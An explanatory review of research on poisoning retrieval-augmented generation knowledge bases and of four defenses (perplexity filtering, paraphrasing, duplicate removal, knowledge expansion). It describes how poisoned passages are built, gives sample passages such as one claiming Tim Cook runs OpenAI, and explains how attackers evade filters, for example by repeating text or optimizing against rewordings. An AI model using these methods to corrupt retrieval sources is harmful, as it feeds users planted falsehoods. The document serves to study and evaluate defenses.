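# Perplexity filtering, paraphrasing and duplicate removal as defenses against poisoned RAG knowledge bases

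## How a knowledge base is poisoned and how the four defenses work

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model answers a question using documents that the system looks up at that moment, rather than its training data alone. Facebook AI Research, now part of Meta, introduced it in 2020, and products such as Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity rely on it. A model's training data stop at some date, and the model sometimes invents facts. A collection of documents that its owner can update at any time is an inexpensive way to address both problems.

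An attacker who can add text to the knowledge base can try to alter the system's answers without changing the model. Researchers usually test such attacks against the same four simple defenses. Perplexity filtering removes text that a language model finds improbable, query paraphrasing rewords the user's question, duplicate-text filtering removes identical passages, and knowledge expansion retrieves more passages than usual.

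### Retrieval, then an answer

Before any question arrives, the operator cuts the documents into passages and uses an embedding model to turn each one into a vector. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey by Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes the two steps that follow, retrieval and generation. In retrieval, the system embeds the user's question in the same way, compares it with the stored vectors, usually by dot product or cosine similarity, and returns the k closest passages. Many systems then re-rank these with a second model. In generation, the system puts the k passages and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes its answer from them. Neither step includes a check that a passage is true, because retrieval measures similarity to the question and the model treats the retrieved passages as evidence.

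*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025; first version 2024) names Wikipedia editors, people who run websites or post fake news, and insiders with access to a company's private documents as people who could add a poisoned passage. For Wikipedia, it cites an earlier, deliberately cautious estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of the site's documents. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool... He Succeeded* (2026) recounts how the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim. This was probably easy because no accurate page competed with his to answer that question.

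Zou and colleagues assume a fairly weak attacker, who can neither read the knowledge base nor query the language model. The attacker picks a target question and a false target answer, and can add N poisoned passages for that question. The attacker has no access to the retriever in a black-box attack, but has its parameters in a white-box attack. The white-box case is plausible because some systems use public retrievers. Nvidia's ChatRTX, for example, uses by default a retriever that anyone can download.

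### Two kinds of poisoned passage

The first attack targets only retrieval. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to create a single passage that a retriever would return for many different queries, including queries the attacker had never seen. They started with an ordinary passage and replaced its tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) one at a time. To choose replacements that would bring the passage closer to a set of training queries on average, they used the gradient of the similarity score, which requires the retriever's parameters. They took 5,000 such steps to produce a 50-token passage. To cover more topics, they grouped the queries into clusters and made one passage for each.

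This procedure doesn't optimize for grammar or meaning, so the resulting passages have neither. The passage for a cluster of basketball questions contains the run "bracelet rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk parades", in which a few words relate to the topic. The passages are also closely fitted to one retriever. They succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of queries when used against a similar model, and on none when used against a model from a different family.

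Gibberish can displace good passages from the retrieved results, but it cannot steer a language model to a particular answer. To include some meaningful text, Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed conspiracy slogan and optimized only the rest. Ten such passages reached 59.6% of queries, compared with 98.1% for ten passages without the slogan.

A poisoned passage has to be retrieved for the target question and then lead the model to the target answer. PoisonedRAG handles these requirements separately, joining a retrieval text S for the first and an answer text I for the second. In Zou and colleagues' running example, the target question asks who heads OpenAI, and the attacker wants the system to name Tim Cook. GPT-4 wrote the answer text, a few fluent sentences in the style of a news item, saying that Cook, well known from Apple, took over at OpenAI in 2024.

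In the black-box version, the attacker uses the target question itself as the retrieval text, S, and places it before the answer text, I, because no other text is more similar to the question. In the white-box version, the attacker starts with the question and uses the retriever's parameters to alter S until the whole passage is even closer to the question. Zou and colleagues mostly did this with gradient-guided token swaps like those Zhong and colleagues used, so S may be somewhat garbled while I stays fluent. They also tried a method that swaps words only for synonyms. It left the text more natural, but it took more computation and lowered the attack's success rate by a few percentage points on two of three question sets.

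They tested the pieces separately and together on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with a knowledge base of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. With five poisoned passages per question and k set to five, passages consisting only of the question produced the target answer 3% of the time, and gibberish like that of Zhong and colleagues did so 1% of the time. Answer texts alone succeeded 69% of the time, and passages combining retrieval text with answer text succeeded 97% of the time in both versions of the attack. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, answer texts alone reached 100%.

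### Perplexity filtering

Two of the four defenses, perplexity filtering and paraphrasing, come from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both against an attack that appends 20 optimized tokens of nonsense to a harmful request. In that attack, the user is the attacker, and the defenses act on the attacker's prompt. Zou and colleagues applied both defenses to RAG, where the user is innocent and the attacker's text is in the knowledge base.

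Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and for a text of n tokens the perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) ),

the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A model that was always choosing evenly among 20 tokens would have a perplexity of 20. The value belongs to the model and the procedure as much as to the text. In Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page, the same model scores 19.44 or 16.44 on the same test text, depending on how much preceding context it gets for each prediction. A threshold chosen for one set-up therefore cannot simply move to another.

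The filter computes each passage's perplexity and removes passages above a threshold. The operator can run it over the whole knowledge base in advance or only over the passages retrieved for a question. Either way, the defense depends on poisoned text being less probable than clean text. This is true of token-swapped gibberish, but not obviously of a black-box PoisonedRAG passage, which is an ordinary question followed by ordinary prose.

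The white-box passage lies in between, which makes it hard to filter. Suppose a passage has 30 fluent tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3 and 10 odd tokens with an average of 8. The average over all 40 is (30 × 3 + 10 × 8) / 40 = 4.25, which gives a perplexity of about 70. The fluent part alone would score about 20 and the odd part alone about 2,980. A clean passage full of foreign names or figures might well reach 70 too. An attacker can lower the perplexity further by adding fluent text. With 150 fluent tokens around the same 10 odd ones, it falls to about 27.

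To counter this dilution, Jain and colleagues also cut each prompt into windows of 10 tokens and flagged the prompt if any window scored too high. In the example, a window that coincides with the odd string scores 2,980, and one that half overlaps it scores about 245. But one rare name or formula can also get an otherwise clean text flagged. On harmless instructions, their whole-prompt filter raised false alarms for about 6% and the windowed one for about 9%, averaged over five models. They judged that dropping one user query in ten "would be untenable".

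The filter was nearly perfect against the jailbreaks it was built for, and it still worked when the attacker knew about it. Jain and colleagues gave the attack's optimizer a second goal, low perplexity, and found that it could not meet both goals, because the jailbreak stopped working as the text became more natural. They attributed this to the weakness of the text optimizers of 2023 and said that it might change. This limitation hardly matters for PoisonedRAG, because a language model writes the answer text, which is fluent without any optimization.

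Later jailbreak studies found similar results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers attacks hidden in the material that Google's model reads, reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable text. It also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, all of which are common in company knowledge bases. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, tested a perplexity detector at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluent attacks. The detector flagged none of them at any threshold, including the 346 attacks that succeeded.

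### Query paraphrasing

In the jailbreak setting, paraphrasing means that a second language model rewrites the incoming prompt before the main model reads it. The rewrite usually keeps the harmful request but drops the nonsense suffix. In tests by Jain and colleagues, paraphrasing cut the jailbreak success rate on Vicuna, an open model, from 79% to 5%, the same rate as without any attack. It also lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by about 10%.

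Zou and colleagues reword the user's question instead. "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" might become "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?", and the retriever searches with the new wording. The defense acts before retrieval and does not inspect any passages. It assumes that the attacker has fitted the poisoned passage to the exact wording of the original question, so the retriever will not return it for the reworded one.

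But the rewriting no longer changes the attacker's text. Rewriting every passage in the knowledge base would, but Zou and colleagues rule that out as too expensive. A good retriever matches meanings, so it places the two versions of the OpenAI question close together, and a passage near one will generally be near the other. Even if the retrieval text stopped helping, the answer text would still be about who runs OpenAI. On HotpotQA, answer texts succeeded with no retrieval text in front of them, which suggests that being on topic can be enough for an attack to work. Paraphrasing should work best against passages that exploit a quirk in how the retriever handles one particular wording.

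### Duplicate-text filtering

Duplicate removal does not appear in Jain and colleagues' paper. Zou and colleagues added it because their own attack generates the N passages for a question independently, so some of them might be identical. The filter uses SHA-256, a standard function that maps any text to a short fingerprint, and removes passages whose fingerprints match. It takes little compute and can run over the whole knowledge base before the first question.

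Hash-based duplicate removal works only if the attacker inserts exactly the same text more than once, because changing even one comma produces an unrelated hash. In the black-box attack, all five passages for a question begin with the target question, but the filter finds no match because GPT-4 words the answer text differently each time. A filter that looked for near-copies or shared openings would be a different defense, and it could delete legitimate passages that resemble each other.

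### Knowledge expansion

In this defense, the operator removes nothing and raises k, the number of passages retrieved for each question. If the attacker has added N passages for a question and k is greater than N, at least k − N of the retrieved passages were not planted for that question. With N = 5, the attacker's passages can make up all of the retrieved passages when k = 5, but at most 10% of them when k = 50.

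The defense assumes that N, the number of poisoned passages, stays small, but an attacker who can add five passages can often add twenty. It also assumes that the language model will answer correctly when most of its passages are clean. However, the extra passages are the ones the retriever ranked lower, and many will be about OpenAI or chief executives without saying who runs the company. Forty-five clean passages that don't answer the question do little to counter five poisoned ones that do. Zou and colleagues also object that a longer prompt makes every answer more expensive, even when no one has attacked the system.

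### How researchers measure success

The attack success rate (ASR) has two meanings in this literature. Zhong and colleagues use it for the share of test queries that retrieve at least one poisoned passage among the top k, where k is usually 20, while Zou and colleagues use it for the share of target questions that receive the target answer. The two rates can differ greatly for the same attack. When Zou and colleagues ran the gibberish attack on Natural Questions, its passages made up 99% of those retrieved but produced the target answer only 1% of the time.

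Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the target answer appears anywhere in the model's reply, so a reply that mentions Tim Cook only to deny that he runs OpenAI would count. When they graded replies by hand, the success rates were mostly similar. For the black-box attack on Google's PaLM 2, the rate was 98% by hand and 97% automatically, but for one smaller model under the white-box attack, it was 88% by hand and 96% automatically.

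The ASR measures a filter's performance only indirectly, while three other measures describe the filter itself. The miss rate is the share of poisoned passages that it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean passages that it removes. Moving the threshold to lower one rate tends to raise the other. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. At 1.0 the filter separates the two perfectly, and at 0.5 it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, poisoned passages tend to score lower than clean ones.

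An AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that would be unacceptable in practice. Suppose an attacker adds five poisoned passages for each of 100 questions to the 2,681,468 clean passages of Natural Questions. A filter with a false-positive rate of only 1%, run over the whole knowledge base, would delete almost 27,000 clean passages to catch at most 500 poisoned ones. For that use, the miss rate at a very low false-positive rate is more informative.

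## The original tests by Zhong et al. and PoisonedRAG

A language model assigns very low probability to Zhong and colleagues' gibberish passages, and the retriever gives them unusually long vectors. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, the researchers tested a defense based on each of these properties, and both worked almost perfectly. The following year, Zou and colleagues tested the four standard defenses against PoisonedRAG. In the best result, the attack still succeeded on about two in five questions.

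### Improbable text and long vectors

To test perplexity filtering, Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, to compute the average log-probability per token of Wikipedia passages and of ten poisoned passages. They had optimized the poisoned passages on Natural Questions against Contriever, an open retriever from Meta. The score is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so filtering by either measure is equivalent. The scores of the two groups hardly overlapped, but Zhong and colleagues did not pick a threshold or report error rates. With only ten poisoned passages, even a filter that caught all of them could have a true miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The result is still easy to believe because the poisoned passages were not fluent. Zhong and colleagues warned that it might not last, because an attacker could also optimize for fluency.

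The second defense depends on how the retriever scores passages. With the dot product, the similarity of a question q and a passage p is

sim(q, p) = ‖E(q)‖ · ‖E(p)‖ · cos θ,

where E gives the vector, ‖·‖ its length, and θ is the angle between the two vectors. The question's length is the same for every passage, so only the passage's length and the angle affect the ranking. A passage meant for thousands of different queries can't point toward all of them at once, but a longer vector raises its score for every query that lies in roughly its direction. Optimization therefore tends to produce long vectors.

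Zhong and colleagues limited the length to a constant α:

E_clip(p) = E(p) · min(‖E(p)‖, α) / ‖E(p)‖.

A vector longer than α keeps its direction and shrinks to length α, while a shorter one doesn't change. The formula printed in the paper has the fraction upside down. With α = 1.75, it would stretch a vector of length 8.5 to about 41, which would help the attacker. The results must therefore come from the version described above.

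With α = 1.75, the attack success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.6%. Accuracy without an attack, measured as the share of queries with a correct passage among the top 20, also fell, from 56.7% to 53.4%. The exact limit mattered little, since the attack succeeded on only 7.2% of queries even at α = 2.25, and accuracy stayed between 52% and 54% for every limit from 1.5 to 2.25. As α approaches zero, all vectors have the same length and the ranking depends only on the angle, as it does with cosine similarity. The attack then failed completely, and accuracy was 49.8%.

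Clipping vector lengths may not work as a defense with other retrievers. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the attack, though not the defenses, and largely confirmed its success rates. They also measured vector lengths in a variant of the attack that needs no sample queries. With Contriever, the vectors of poisoned passages had an average length of 8.51, about five times the average of 1.69 for clean passages. With Dragon+, a newer retriever, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65, a difference of only 8%, which leaves little for clipping to remove. Dragon+ resisted this variant fairly well without clipping, but passages optimized on sample queries still worked against it.

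PoisonedRAG's success also depends little on embedding length. Its black-box passages open with the target question, so their embeddings already point in a similar direction to the question's. When Zou and colleagues replaced the dot product with cosine similarity, which ignores length, the black-box success rate on Natural Questions went from 97% to 99%.

### The PoisonedRAG experiments

Zou and colleagues drew 100 target questions from each of three question sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. MS-MARCO's 8.8 million passages come from web documents. All the questions have short factual answers. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each, and they checked that it was wrong. In the default set-up, N and k are both 5, Contriever retrieves the passages and PaLM 2 answers. Without an attack, this system answered 70% of the target questions correctly on Natural Questions,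 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO.

They measured retrieval separately, with an F1 score that combines the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned and the share of poisoned passages that the system retrieves. When N equals k, the two shares are equal, so an F1 of 0.83 means that 83% of the retrieved passages were poisoned. The table gives the results for paraphrasing and duplicate-text filtering.

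| Question set and attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, paraphrasing | ASR, duplicate-text filtering | Poisoned share of retrieved passages, no defense | Poisoned share, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, black-box | 97% | 87% | 97% | 96% | 83% |
| Natural Questions, white-box | 97% | 93% | 97% | 100% | 94% |
| HotpotQA, black-box | 99% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, white-box | 94% | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
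| MS-MARCO, black-box | 91% | 79% | 91% | 89% | 70% |
| MS-MARCO, white-box | 90% | 81% | 90% | 94% | 80% |

Knowledge expansion worked better, lowering the success rate on HotpotQA to 41% for the black-box attack and 43% for the white-box attack when k was raised to 50. Zou and colleagues fairly call all four defenses insufficient, but expansion more than halved the success rate, while paraphrasing lowered it by 4 to 12 percentage points and duplicate-text filtering did not lower it. They do not report how many ordinary questions the system still answered correctly under any of the defenses, so how much the defenses hurt honest users is unknown.

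### Why paraphrasing removed so little

GPT-4 reworded each target question five times, and the system retrieved passages for each version and answered it. Each paraphrasing figure therefore covers 500 reworded questions. The poisoned passages were still those made for the original wording.

An experiment with incomplete passages explains much of the result. Zou and colleagues left out the question, which serves as the retrieval text, and inserted only the black-box answer texts. These still made up 99% of the retrieved passages on HotpotQA, 48% on Natural Questions and 36% on MS-MARCO. Paraphrasing likewise displaced no poisoned passages on HotpotQA, some on Natural Questions and more on MS-MARCO. Where an answer text is close enough to the question by itself, rewording the question changes nothing. The retrieval text matters on the other two sets, but it kept most of its effect after paraphrasing.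 On Natural Questions, the poisoned share was 83% after paraphrasing, compared with 48% without the retrieval text. Even without it, the answer texts produced the target answer 57% of the time on MS-MARCO.

On HotpotQA, however, paraphrasing lowered the success rate by 6 points for the black-box attack and 8 for the white-box attack, even though all five retrieved passages were still poisoned. Retrieval cannot explain the drop. The language model also received the reworded question, so it may have phrased its answer differently, and the automatic check counts only replies that contain the exact target answer. Some rewordings may also have changed the question's meaning. Part of paraphrasing's small benefit may therefore come from the scoring method.

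Paraphrasing displaced fewer white-box passages than black-box ones on both Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, even though the attacker fits white-box passages to the retriever's response to one particular wording. The white-box passages probably scored further above the clean passages to begin with, so they could lose some of that margin and stay in the top five. Vector length may explain part of the margin. Under cosine similarity, which ignores length, the white-box share of retrieved passages on MS-MARCO fell from 94% to 76%, while the black-box share rose from 89% to 93%.

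Each set has 100 target questions, so a difference of a few points, such as the white-box drop on Natural Questions from 97% to 93%, could easily be chance. But paraphrasing lowered the success rate in all six comparisons, so it probably has some effect.

Bigger changes to the search query may work better than paraphrasing. Zou and colleagues also attacked an agent, a language model that writes its own searches over several steps. For a question about a television season, it might search only for "Chicago Fire Season 4", dropping most of the question. Black-box attacks on the agent succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO, far below the rates under paraphrasing. The agent differs from the basic system in other ways, so the shorter queries may not fully explain the lower rates.

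Self-RAG and CRAG, two RAG designs meant to improve accuracy rather than security, lowered the success rate more than paraphrasing did on every dataset and for both attacks. In Self-RAG, the model decides when to use retrieved text and critiques its own output. CRAG adds a small model that grades the retrieved passages. The attacks still succeeded on 70% to 87% of questions, because poisoned passages are relevant to the question, and relevance is much of what these designs check.

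### Why exact duplicates never appeared

Duplicate-text filtering left every success rate and retrieval score unchanged to two decimal places because GPT-4 had worded every answer text differently. Varying the wording took the attacker almost no effort. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 needed an average of 1.62 tries per passage to produce a text that led to the target answer, or about eight tries for all five passages.

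Even if the poisoned passages were identical, a filter that kept one copy could leave the system exposed, as the experiments on dilution indicate.

### Why dilution helps only partly

Zou and colleagues varied the number of poisoned passages among the five that the language model received. On Natural Questions, the black-box attack succeeded 48% of the time with one poisoned passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. With one poisoned passage, it succeeded 54% of the time on HotpotQA and 44% on MS-MARCO. The white-box attack succeeded between 35% and 51% of the time with one poisoned passage.

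Only some of these successes were on questions that the system would have got wrong anyway. On Natural Questions, it answered 30 of the 100 questions incorrectly without an attack. Even if the single poisoned passage succeeded on all 30, it must also have succeeded on at least 18 that the system had answered correctly. By the same reasoning, the minimum is 34 on HotpotQA and 27 on MS-MARCO.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes the more optimistic claim that PoisonedRAG works only when poisoned passages outnumber those with the correct answer. "Only" looks too strong, given how often one poisoned passage among five was enough. But the comparison with correct passages is probably the right one, because a clean passage need not contain the answer. Li and colleagues report an average of 1.2 passages labeled as relevant per Natural Questions query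 and 1.1 per MS-MARCO query, though the labels surely miss some useful passages. Still, when one of five passages is poisoned, often only about one of the others is correct, and a success rate near half is what one might expect if the model were equally likely to follow either.

In one failed attack, the question was who wrote "What Child Is This?", and the attacker's answer was John Newton. The retrieved passages included a clean one with the correct information, that William Chatterton Dix wrote the lyrics in 1865, and GPT-4 answered Dix. It may have been able to answer correctly without that passage.

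These numbers may explain why retrieving 50 passages did not protect HotpotQA. Once k exceeds N, the retriever returns nearly all of the attacker's passages, and the extra clean passages may rarely contain the answer. The retriever can also miss the correct passage. In Zhong et al.'s clipping experiment, Contriever put a correct passage in its top 20 for only 56.7% of Natural Questions queries, even without an attack.

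Expansion still helps against an attacker limited to five passages, who did much worse at k = 50 than at k = 5. But Zou and colleagues found that the attack's success rate at k = 50 rose again as they added more poisoned passages. Expansion also lengthens the model's input. Natural Questions passages average 79 words, so the model must process almost 4,000 words per question at k = 50, instead of about 400 at k = 5.

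### Why perplexity filtering failed

Zou and colleagues computed the perplexity of every clean and poisoned passage and drew ROC curves, which plot the share of poisoned passages a filter catches against the share of clean passages it removes at each threshold. The perplexities of the two groups overlapped so heavily that any threshold that caught nearly all the poisoned passages also removed a large share of the clean ones. White-box passages were slightly easier to detect than black-box ones.

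Optimization by itself made passages only a little easier to catch, even though the white-box attack uses the same kind of token swapping that made Zhong and colleagues' passages so easy to detect with GPT-2. One white-box passage, for a question about when the iPhone SE came out, begins "chanting when? someone doing se se come out sounded". Those nine words are as odd as the text in the earlier attack, but the 32 words of ordinary GPT-4 prose that follow bring the perplexity down.

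The comparison between the two papers is not exact, because it is unclear which model calculated perplexity in the later one. Zou and colleagues write that they used "the cl100k_base model from OpenAI tiktoken". But cl100k_base is an encoding, a set of rules for splitting text into tokens, and not a language model. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) describes it as one of the encodings of tiktoken, a tokenizer. Given the sentence "tiktoken is great!", it returns six integers, not the token probabilities that perplexity requires.

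GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both use this encoding, so one of OpenAI's models may have done the scoring. Zou and colleagues may also have used the encoding only to split the text and taken the probabilities from some other model. Neither the technical report nor the conference version names the scoring model, so nobody can reproduce the curves or choose a threshold from the paper's description. The choice of model could also have affected the result. GPT-4 wrote the answer texts, and a closely related model would probably assign them lower perplexity than an unrelated one would, making the filter look worse. Later researchers scored PoisonedRAG passages with GPT-2.

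Even a filter much better than this one would remove many clean passages if run over a whole knowledge base. The 1% false-positive rate would remove almost 27,000 clean passages from Natural Questions, about 52,300 from HotpotQA and about 88,400 from MS-MARCO. On Natural Questions, a filter that caught all 500 poisoned passages would have to remove fewer than one clean passage in about 5,400 for most of the passages it removed to be poisoned.

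An operator can reduce the damage from false positives by filtering only the passages retrieved for each question. The knowledge base would then stay intact, and with k = 5 and no attack, a 1% false-positive rate would remove a clean passage for about one question in 20. However, this doesn't make poisoned passages easier to distinguish from clean ones, and the overlap in the ROC curves implies that any filter that stops most of the attack would have a false-positive rate far above 1%.

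### Fixed attacks tested by their inventors

The attacker in these experiments did not adapt to the defenses, but this hardly matters for a defense that fails anyway. An attacker who knows that the system paraphrases questions can do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the 87% success rate on Natural Questions is roughly the minimum to expect from an attacker who adapts to paraphrasing.

Zhong and colleagues describe no attempt to optimize passages against the clipped retriever, so the 0.6% success rate applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the clipping, which is a much easier test than an attacker who adapts to it. They expected that attacks on a narrower range of queries might be harder to detect by vector length. PoisonedRAG supports this expectation, since it aims each passage at a single question and works just as well when vector length doesn't affect retrieval.

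The inventors of an attack also have little reason to search for the best version of each defense. Zou and colleagues used exact hashes and one perplexity score per passage, although Jain and colleagues had already tried scoring short windows of text. Zou and colleagues also did not combine defenses, for example by paraphrasing the question and retrieving 50 passages. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) complain more broadly that earlier work explored many poisoning strategies without thoroughly assessing the practical threat they pose. The PoisonedRAG results are strong evidence against the four defenses in their simplest forms, used one at a time, but they don't show how well tuned or combined versions would do.

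## Tests against later attacks, including some built to pass the defenses

After PoisonedRAG, researchers began to build attacks that account for a defense when constructing the poisoned passages. These attacks show how well the defense works against an attacker who knows about it. Other recent attacks pass the same defenses without being designed to, either because a language model writes the whole passage or because the attack needs only one passage per question. Researchers have tested perplexity filtering and paraphrasing against both kinds of attack, but they have tested duplicate-text filtering and knowledge expansion mostly against the second.

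### Perplexity filtering

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-GCG*, add 32 tokens to a PoisonedRAG passage. They choose the tokens using gradients from both the retriever and the language model, so that the passage ranks high and pushes the model toward the target answer. The attacker adds only one passage per question but needs the parameters of both models. On MS-MARCO, with Contriever as the retriever and the open model Qwen2 writing the answers, the extra tokens raised the attack success rate from 49% to 96%.

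The extra tokens also made the passages easier to detect. Wang and colleagues scored the passages with Llama 3 and found noticeably higher perplexities than for ordinary MS-MARCO passages. They then changed the optimization to discard any candidate whose perplexity fell outside the range of clean text. The retriever still returned every poisoned passage, and the attack succeeded 73% of the time. For comparison, they report a success rate for unoptimized passages of 54% in the text but 49% in the table. The 49% figure is probably right, since it matches their main results.

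The limit therefore removed about half of the gain from optimization. Some of that loss may come from a shorter run, because the 73% result used 32 optimization steps and the 96% result used 64. A plain PoisonedRAG passage, whose perplexity is hard to distinguish from that of clean text, succeeds 49% of the time, so the attacker would still have that option if a filter caught every optimized token.

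Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found a much easier way to get past the filter, which is to repeat the poisoned text within the document. Their poisoned documents contain instructions to the language model instead of false facts. These instructions have little in common with the user's question, so the attacker adds about ten optimized tokens to get the document retrieved. Finding these tokens requires querying the embedding model but not access to its parameters. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, the researchers used GPT-2 to score 100 poisoned and 100 clean documents. The poisoned documents had an average perplexity of 154.1, compared with 46.6 for the clean ones. When the poisoned text appeared twice in the same document, its average fell to 14.4.

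The drop follows from the formula for perplexity. After reading the text once, the model predicts the second copy almost perfectly, so the second copy adds almost nothing to the sum of negative log-probabilities but doubles the number of tokens. The average per token falls by about half, which reduces the perplexity to about its square root. The square root of 154.1 is 12.4, close to the measured value.

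This works against a filter that computes one score per document and removes only documents with high scores. Scoring short windows separately would still expose the first copy, and a defender could easily add a check for repeated text within a document. Splitting documents into passages might also separate the copies, leaving each with its original perplexity. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that splitting is a practical problem for attackers, who don't know where the cuts will fall. Many earlier attacks did much worse when a cut split the poisoned text.

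Confundo is built to pass a perplexity filter. Hu and colleagues fine-tune a language model to write poisoned passages, rewarding it for passages that a retriever returns and that produce the desired answer. The reward also depends on perplexity, to discourage text that a filter could detect. The attacker trains the model once and can then use it to produce passages for any number of questions.

Zhong and colleagues warned in 2023 that attackers might optimize for fluency, but a passage written entirely by a language model may not need that optimization. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built an attack to produce vague answers instead of false ones. The poisoned passage suggests that sources conflict or that the matter is unsettled, and the system gives a fluent but noncommittal answer, which they call a soft failure. A language model writes and revises the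 passage to make the system's answers less useful, and the procedure includes no perplexity limit.

Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to score these passages alongside clean passages that the retriever had returned.

| Question set | Mean perplexity, clean | Mean perplexity, poisoned | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

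Mean perplexity is misleading here. On Natural Questions, clean passages have more than twice the mean perplexity of poisoned ones, yet the poisoned passage scores higher in about 55% of clean-poisoned pairs. A few clean passages with very high perplexities raise the clean mean, while most score about as low as the poisoned ones or lower.

On HotpotQA, the filter partly separates poisoned passages from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.760. But at that AUROC, a threshold set at the score of a randomly chosen poisoned passage would remove, on average, 24% of the clean passages. The retriever has already selected these passages for the question, so removing them would hurt ordinary answers.

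On FiQA, the poisoned passages were more fluent than the clean ones. An operator could reverse the filter to remove passages with low perplexity, which would raise the AUROC to 0.803. By the same calculation, the reversed filter would remove about 20% of the clean passages on average, starting with the most fluent. It would also do worse than chance on HotpotQA, so an operator would have to know in advance whether to remove low-perplexity or high-perplexity passages from a given knowledge base.

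### Paraphrasing

CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses one poisoned passage per question. The passage begins with the target question, as in PoisonedRAG, then describes the correct answer as outdated and the target answer as the latest finding. The attacker must therefore know the correct answer. One version fills in a fixed template, and the other uses a language model to rewrite the filled-in template as more natural prose. Neither version includes a step designed to counter paraphrasing.

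In the tests, GPT-4o-mini reworded each question and then answered it from five retrieved passages, at most one of which was poisoned. The researchers ran PoisonedRAG under the same limit of one poisoned passage.

| Question set and attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, paraphrasing | Poisoned passage retrieved, no defense | Poisoned passage retrieved, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | 69% | 65% | 99% | 91% |
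| Natural Questions, CorruptRAG (template) | 97% | 91% | 98% | 99% |
| Natural Questions, CorruptRAG (rewritten) | 95% | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG | 83% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, CorruptRAG (template) | 98% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, CorruptRAG (rewritten) | 97% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO, PoisonedRAG | 69% | 54% | 97% | 80% |
| MS-MARCO, CorruptRAG (template) | 92% | 74% | 95% | 82% |
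| MS-MARCO, CorruptRAG (rewritten) | 96% | 79% | 99% | 88% |

Paraphrasing helped most on MS-MARCO, as it had in the original tests. The drop of 15 to 18 percentage points is somewhat larger than the 12 points that Zou and colleagues measured with five black-box passages per question. Most of the drop comes from passages the retriever missed, which probably explains the difference, since an attacker with a single passage has no others that might still be retrieved.

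The HotpotQA results also help explain why paraphrasing lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate in the original tests without displacing any poisoned passages. The original tests looked for an exact match, whereas the CorruptRAG paper used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a reply gave the target answer in any wording, and paraphrasing no longer lowered the success rate. The answering model and the number of poisoned passages also changed, but the result supports the suspicion that exact matching had produced part of the benefit. On MS-MARCO, PoisonedRAG's success rate was 58% by exact matching, 69% when judged by GPT-4o-mini, and 73% when judged by people.

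Paraphrasing weakened the soft-failure attack even less. The attack's success rate, measured as the share of answers that were vague but not refusals, fell from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions, from 98% to 95% on FiQA and from 85% to 84% on HotpotQA.

Chang and colleagues tested an attacker who expects paraphrasing. With five rewordings per question, the retriever still returned the poisoned document more than 90% of the time on eight of eleven question sets. This happened even though the attack seems vulnerable to paraphrasing, since its instructions are unrelated to the question and its optimized tokens fit one wording of it. The clearest exception was TREC-COVID, a biomedical set, where the rate fell to about 44% from 88% in their main tests.

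They then optimized the tokens against the average embedding of several rewordings and tested them on rewordings not used in the optimization. Retrieval recovered on all eleven sets, rising from 95.8% to 97.6% on SciDocs, a set of scientific papers. An attacker can thus target the meaning that the rewordings share, which paraphrasing must preserve for the system to answer the same question.

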